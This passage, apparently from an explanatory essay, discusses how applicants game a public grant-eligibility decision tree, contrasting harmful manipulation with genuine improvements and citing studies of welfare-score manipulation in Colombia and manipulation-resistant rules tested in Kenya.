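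The office could respond by lowering the limit to 200. By the same calculation, people with up to 2,000 euros would then move enough money to qualify, and people with more wouldn't bother. The grant would again go to exactly the people the office wanted to pay. But a household with 1,500 euros, which deserves the grant, would have to hide 1,300 of it at a cost of 650. An honest household, or one with no relative to help, would get nothing. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Smitha Milli and colleagues show that this burden can fall more heavily on groups for whom changing their data is harder.

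### Responses that are real improvements

People often change both what the rule measures and what the office cares about, whereas the model assumes they change only the first. If Marta's rent is 600 euros a month, she could use 600 euros of her savings to pay off one of the three months she owes. Her savings would fall to 2,000 euros and she would still be two months behind, so she would qualify for payment under the tree. She would also owe her landlord less, which should please the office.

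Other lines of the same tree reward harmful changes. A childless household with a low income, few savings and one month of unpaid rent gets nothing, but if it skips another month's rent, it gets a grant. Its arrears are real, but the rule has helped to cause them. Anyone who reads the tree can notice this incentive before the council adopts the rule, whereas the same incentive could go unnoticed in a network until applicants discovered it.

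In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan ask how to reward useful effort. Their example is a student who can raise a grade by studying or by cheating. They prove that if any reasonable grading rule can encourage a particular mix of effort, a simple weighted sum of the scores can too. So, at least in their model, the decision maker doesn't need a complicated rule to get people to study.

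Rules that people use as advice need to reflect what causes what. A network may have learned that households with a certain kind of bank account rarely lose their homes. Opening such an account might make a household more secure or might change nothing, and records of who had one can't settle which. A tree distilled from the network would contain the same correlation, which would then serve as advice to open an account.

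Telling people what counts can also make their files more accurate. *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas handout for people facing cuts, lists facts that affect the assessment, such as pressure sores, recent fevers and help with turning over in bed. The list could remind people with these problems to mention them, and the case of the amputee's foot suggests that assessors do miss things. Someone could also use the list to invent symptoms.

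### Evidence from Colombia and Kenya

People do game rules in practice. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examines Colombia's poverty score, which qualified households for welfare programmes if they scored below a threshold. After local officials received the formula, suspiciously many scores suddenly fell just below the threshold. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were helping households qualify in order to win their votes.

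This is evidence against letting the people who record the data know the formula while keeping it secret from everyone else. It is weaker evidence against publishing the formula to applicants, who can't always alter their own records. If the public also knows the rule, neighbours and journalists can at least ask why so many households score just below the limit.

In their 2020 paper *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested a way to make rules harder to manipulate. They paid people in Kenya according to how a rule classified their mobile phone use, which gave people a reason to change how they used their phones. The researchers measured how hard each habit was to change and built rules that relied less on habits that were easy to change. Those rules did better than conventional ones once people responded to the incentives, even though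 the rules were public.

A grants office could apply the same idea by replacing the savings balance on the day of application with the average over six months, which is harder to fake. But it shouldn't rely too heavily on facts that applicants can't change. A rule based only on age and past income would be almost impossible to game, but a refused household could do nothing to qualify next time, although it could still contest a wrong entry.

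The office should also check its records before distilling a new rule. If many households now report savings of just under 2,000 euros, a network trained on those records will learn from behaviour that the old rule produced. A chart of reported savings by year would show the change.
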